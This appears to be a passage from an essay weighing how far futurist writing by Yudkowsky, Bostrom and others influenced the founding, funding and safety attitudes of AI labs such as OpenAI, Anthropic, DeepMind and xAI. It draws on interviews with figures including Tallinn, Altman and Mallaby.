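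Mistral and DeepSeek are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI, because they started after ChatGPT had shown everyone what to build. Mistral also had a founder from DeepMind. Mallaby told Ferriss that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. Without the American labs, the delay could have been more than eight months, because it's much easier to repeat an advance than to make it first.

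It is not yet known what the founders of Google Brain, Meta's lab, Mistral and DeepSeek read, or whether it affected them. Any of them might have read Kurzweil. These labs can therefore count only as cases with no known connection to futurist writing, which are weaker evidence than cases known to have no connection.

The labs do seem to differ in how much they worry about catastrophe, though the evidence is mostly opinion. According to Mallaby, LeCun puts the chance of disaster at zero. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Scott Alexander, who was close to the community he was writing about, argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those "most capable of feeling shame", and named DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Tallinn thinks Meta's indifference has made recruiting more expensive. In an April 2026 interview on *Manifold*, the physicist Steve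 Hsu's podcast, he said that researchers see a leader as less legitimate if that leader dismisses the danger, and that Zuckerberg's enormous spending on recruits was at least some evidence of this. Meta also needed to catch up with its competitors, which would have been expensive anyway.

Some differences in how labs behave have commercial causes. Meta and Mistral have let anyone download their models, which Mallaby considers reckless because nobody can recall a model once it is out. But he attributes Mistral's choice to its market position, since a company that can't match the best models on quality can still attract users by giving its own away. Mistral might have made the same choice even if its founders had all read *Superintelligence*.

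Reports from China also conflict. Mallaby spent eight days there in 2026, and academics and executives brought up AI safety without his asking. Several professors were warning the public not to install a popular AI agent that takes over a user's computer. Hsu, who had recently visited researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, found them less preoccupied with AGI than Americans. The two accounts, neither of which describes DeepSeek, could both be right, because people can distrust a program that reads all their email without expecting superintelligence.

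xAI shows that a founder can come out of this tradition and still build a less cautious lab. Musk had been talking about existential risk from AI since he met Hassabis in 2012, according to Mallaby. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in the same month he registered xAI as a company. The year before, he had described OpenAI's technology as an example of "training AI to be woke", and a news report that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten took his complaints to mean that a rival chatbot would have fewer restrictions. Musk was objecting to limits on offensive text, so he may have been as afraid of extinction as ever. His fear led him to start another competitor.

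### What the participants think they did

Tallinn has been the most open about his doubts. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, hoping to steer AI toward safety. "Plan A failed," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded didn't sign the pause letter from an organization he co-founded. He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start, because he thought it was good to have a lab that cared about safety but "this is proliferation". He turned down a seat on its board.

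He described his aim as displacing "money that doesn't care", and he told Hsu in an earlier interview that he tried not to speed up the companies and was always a small investor. That is hard to square with leading Anthropic's first round. Whether an investment speeds a company up depends on who else is willing to pay. Suppose a company wants $100 million:

- If other investors are offering $120 million, Tallinn's $10 million replaces $10 million of theirs. The company is no richer, and he gets a voice in it.
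- If others are offering only $80 million, all of his $10 million is extra, and the company can do more.

Few investors would fund AGI in DeepMind's early days, so Tallinn's money was probably money the company would not otherwise have raised. Anthropic had other willing backers in 2021, but some of them may have joined because Tallinn was leading the investment. His opinions have not had much influence. He welcomed Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model in 2026 but said he had played no direct part in it. He now says that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that he can be fairly sure he has an effect but not whether it is good or bad.

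Yudkowsky's regret is mostly about what other people did. In a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, quoted by Big Think, he said of OpenAI's launch, "That was the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this". In another interview, excerpted by Quotewise, he said that OpenAI came out of a conference about how to deal with the risk of an AI disaster, and that it was "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He was probably thinking of the early 2015 conference that convinced Holden Karnofsky. Altman and Musk's emails planning the lab are mainly about Google.

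In 2021 Yudkowsky blamed OpenAI for destroying a "nascent spirit of cooperation" between people working on AI. LessWrong readers debated this in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One doubted that the cooperation would have lasted even without OpenAI. Another argued that OpenAI had created a second leading lab and made its results on scaling public, but conceded that both would presumably have happened eventually. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for over five years wrote that such questions had made them "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times".

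His institute, MIRI, began as an attempt to speed up AI. It now says on its website that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency", but it does not admit to having contributed to the race.

Altman once called Yudkowsky critical to the decision to start OpenAI, but he also says that he and his co-founders "got very close to not starting OpenAI". They talked about it for most of 2015, and he remembers the decision as something like a coin flip. If it was that close, many things could have tipped it, including Bostrom's book, Musk's money, Sutskever's willingness to leave Google, or another startup doing well at the time. Each might have been necessary, though none would have been enough on its own. Altman was urging young founders to be bold when he told this story, so he had reason to make the decision sound closer than it was.

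### Sooner, or at all

Without futurist writing, companies would almost certainly still have built large AI models. Google had the money, the chips, the researchers and the transformer. It is less certain that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would have existed. Anthropic needed founders who had met at OpenAI and thought it wasn't careful enough, and it's hard to imagine that group without the fear of AI that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spread. OpenAI might or might not have been founded. DeepMind's founders could perhaps have waited until AlexNet gave investors a commercial reason to invest, which would have delayed them by two or three years.

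*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Language models reach the public in a "productivity spring" in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's actual release, and take over office work without years of hype. A delay of two or three years is a reasonable guess if OpenAI's main contribution was to scale up early, though the story is fiction and the essay warns against drawing strong conclusions from it.

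The evidence that the writing affected the form of the labs is stronger. An advertising company adding a language model to its search engine would have had no reason to cap its investors' profits or promise to help a competitor finish first. It might not have used the term "AGI" either. Without the writing, the labs would also have employed some different people. The journalist who profiled Yudkowsky in DT Next routinely meets employees of top AI companies who say, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel inspired their choice of career. Without it, they might have gone into finance or taken the same jobs for the salary.

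In the imagined slower world, nobody in 2025 discusses catastrophic risks, even as AI takes over help desk work. That might be worse than having less time, if nobody would have used the extra years to study how to control AI. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, by a safety advocate who had signed the pause letter, still calls OpenAI a "net-positive influence".
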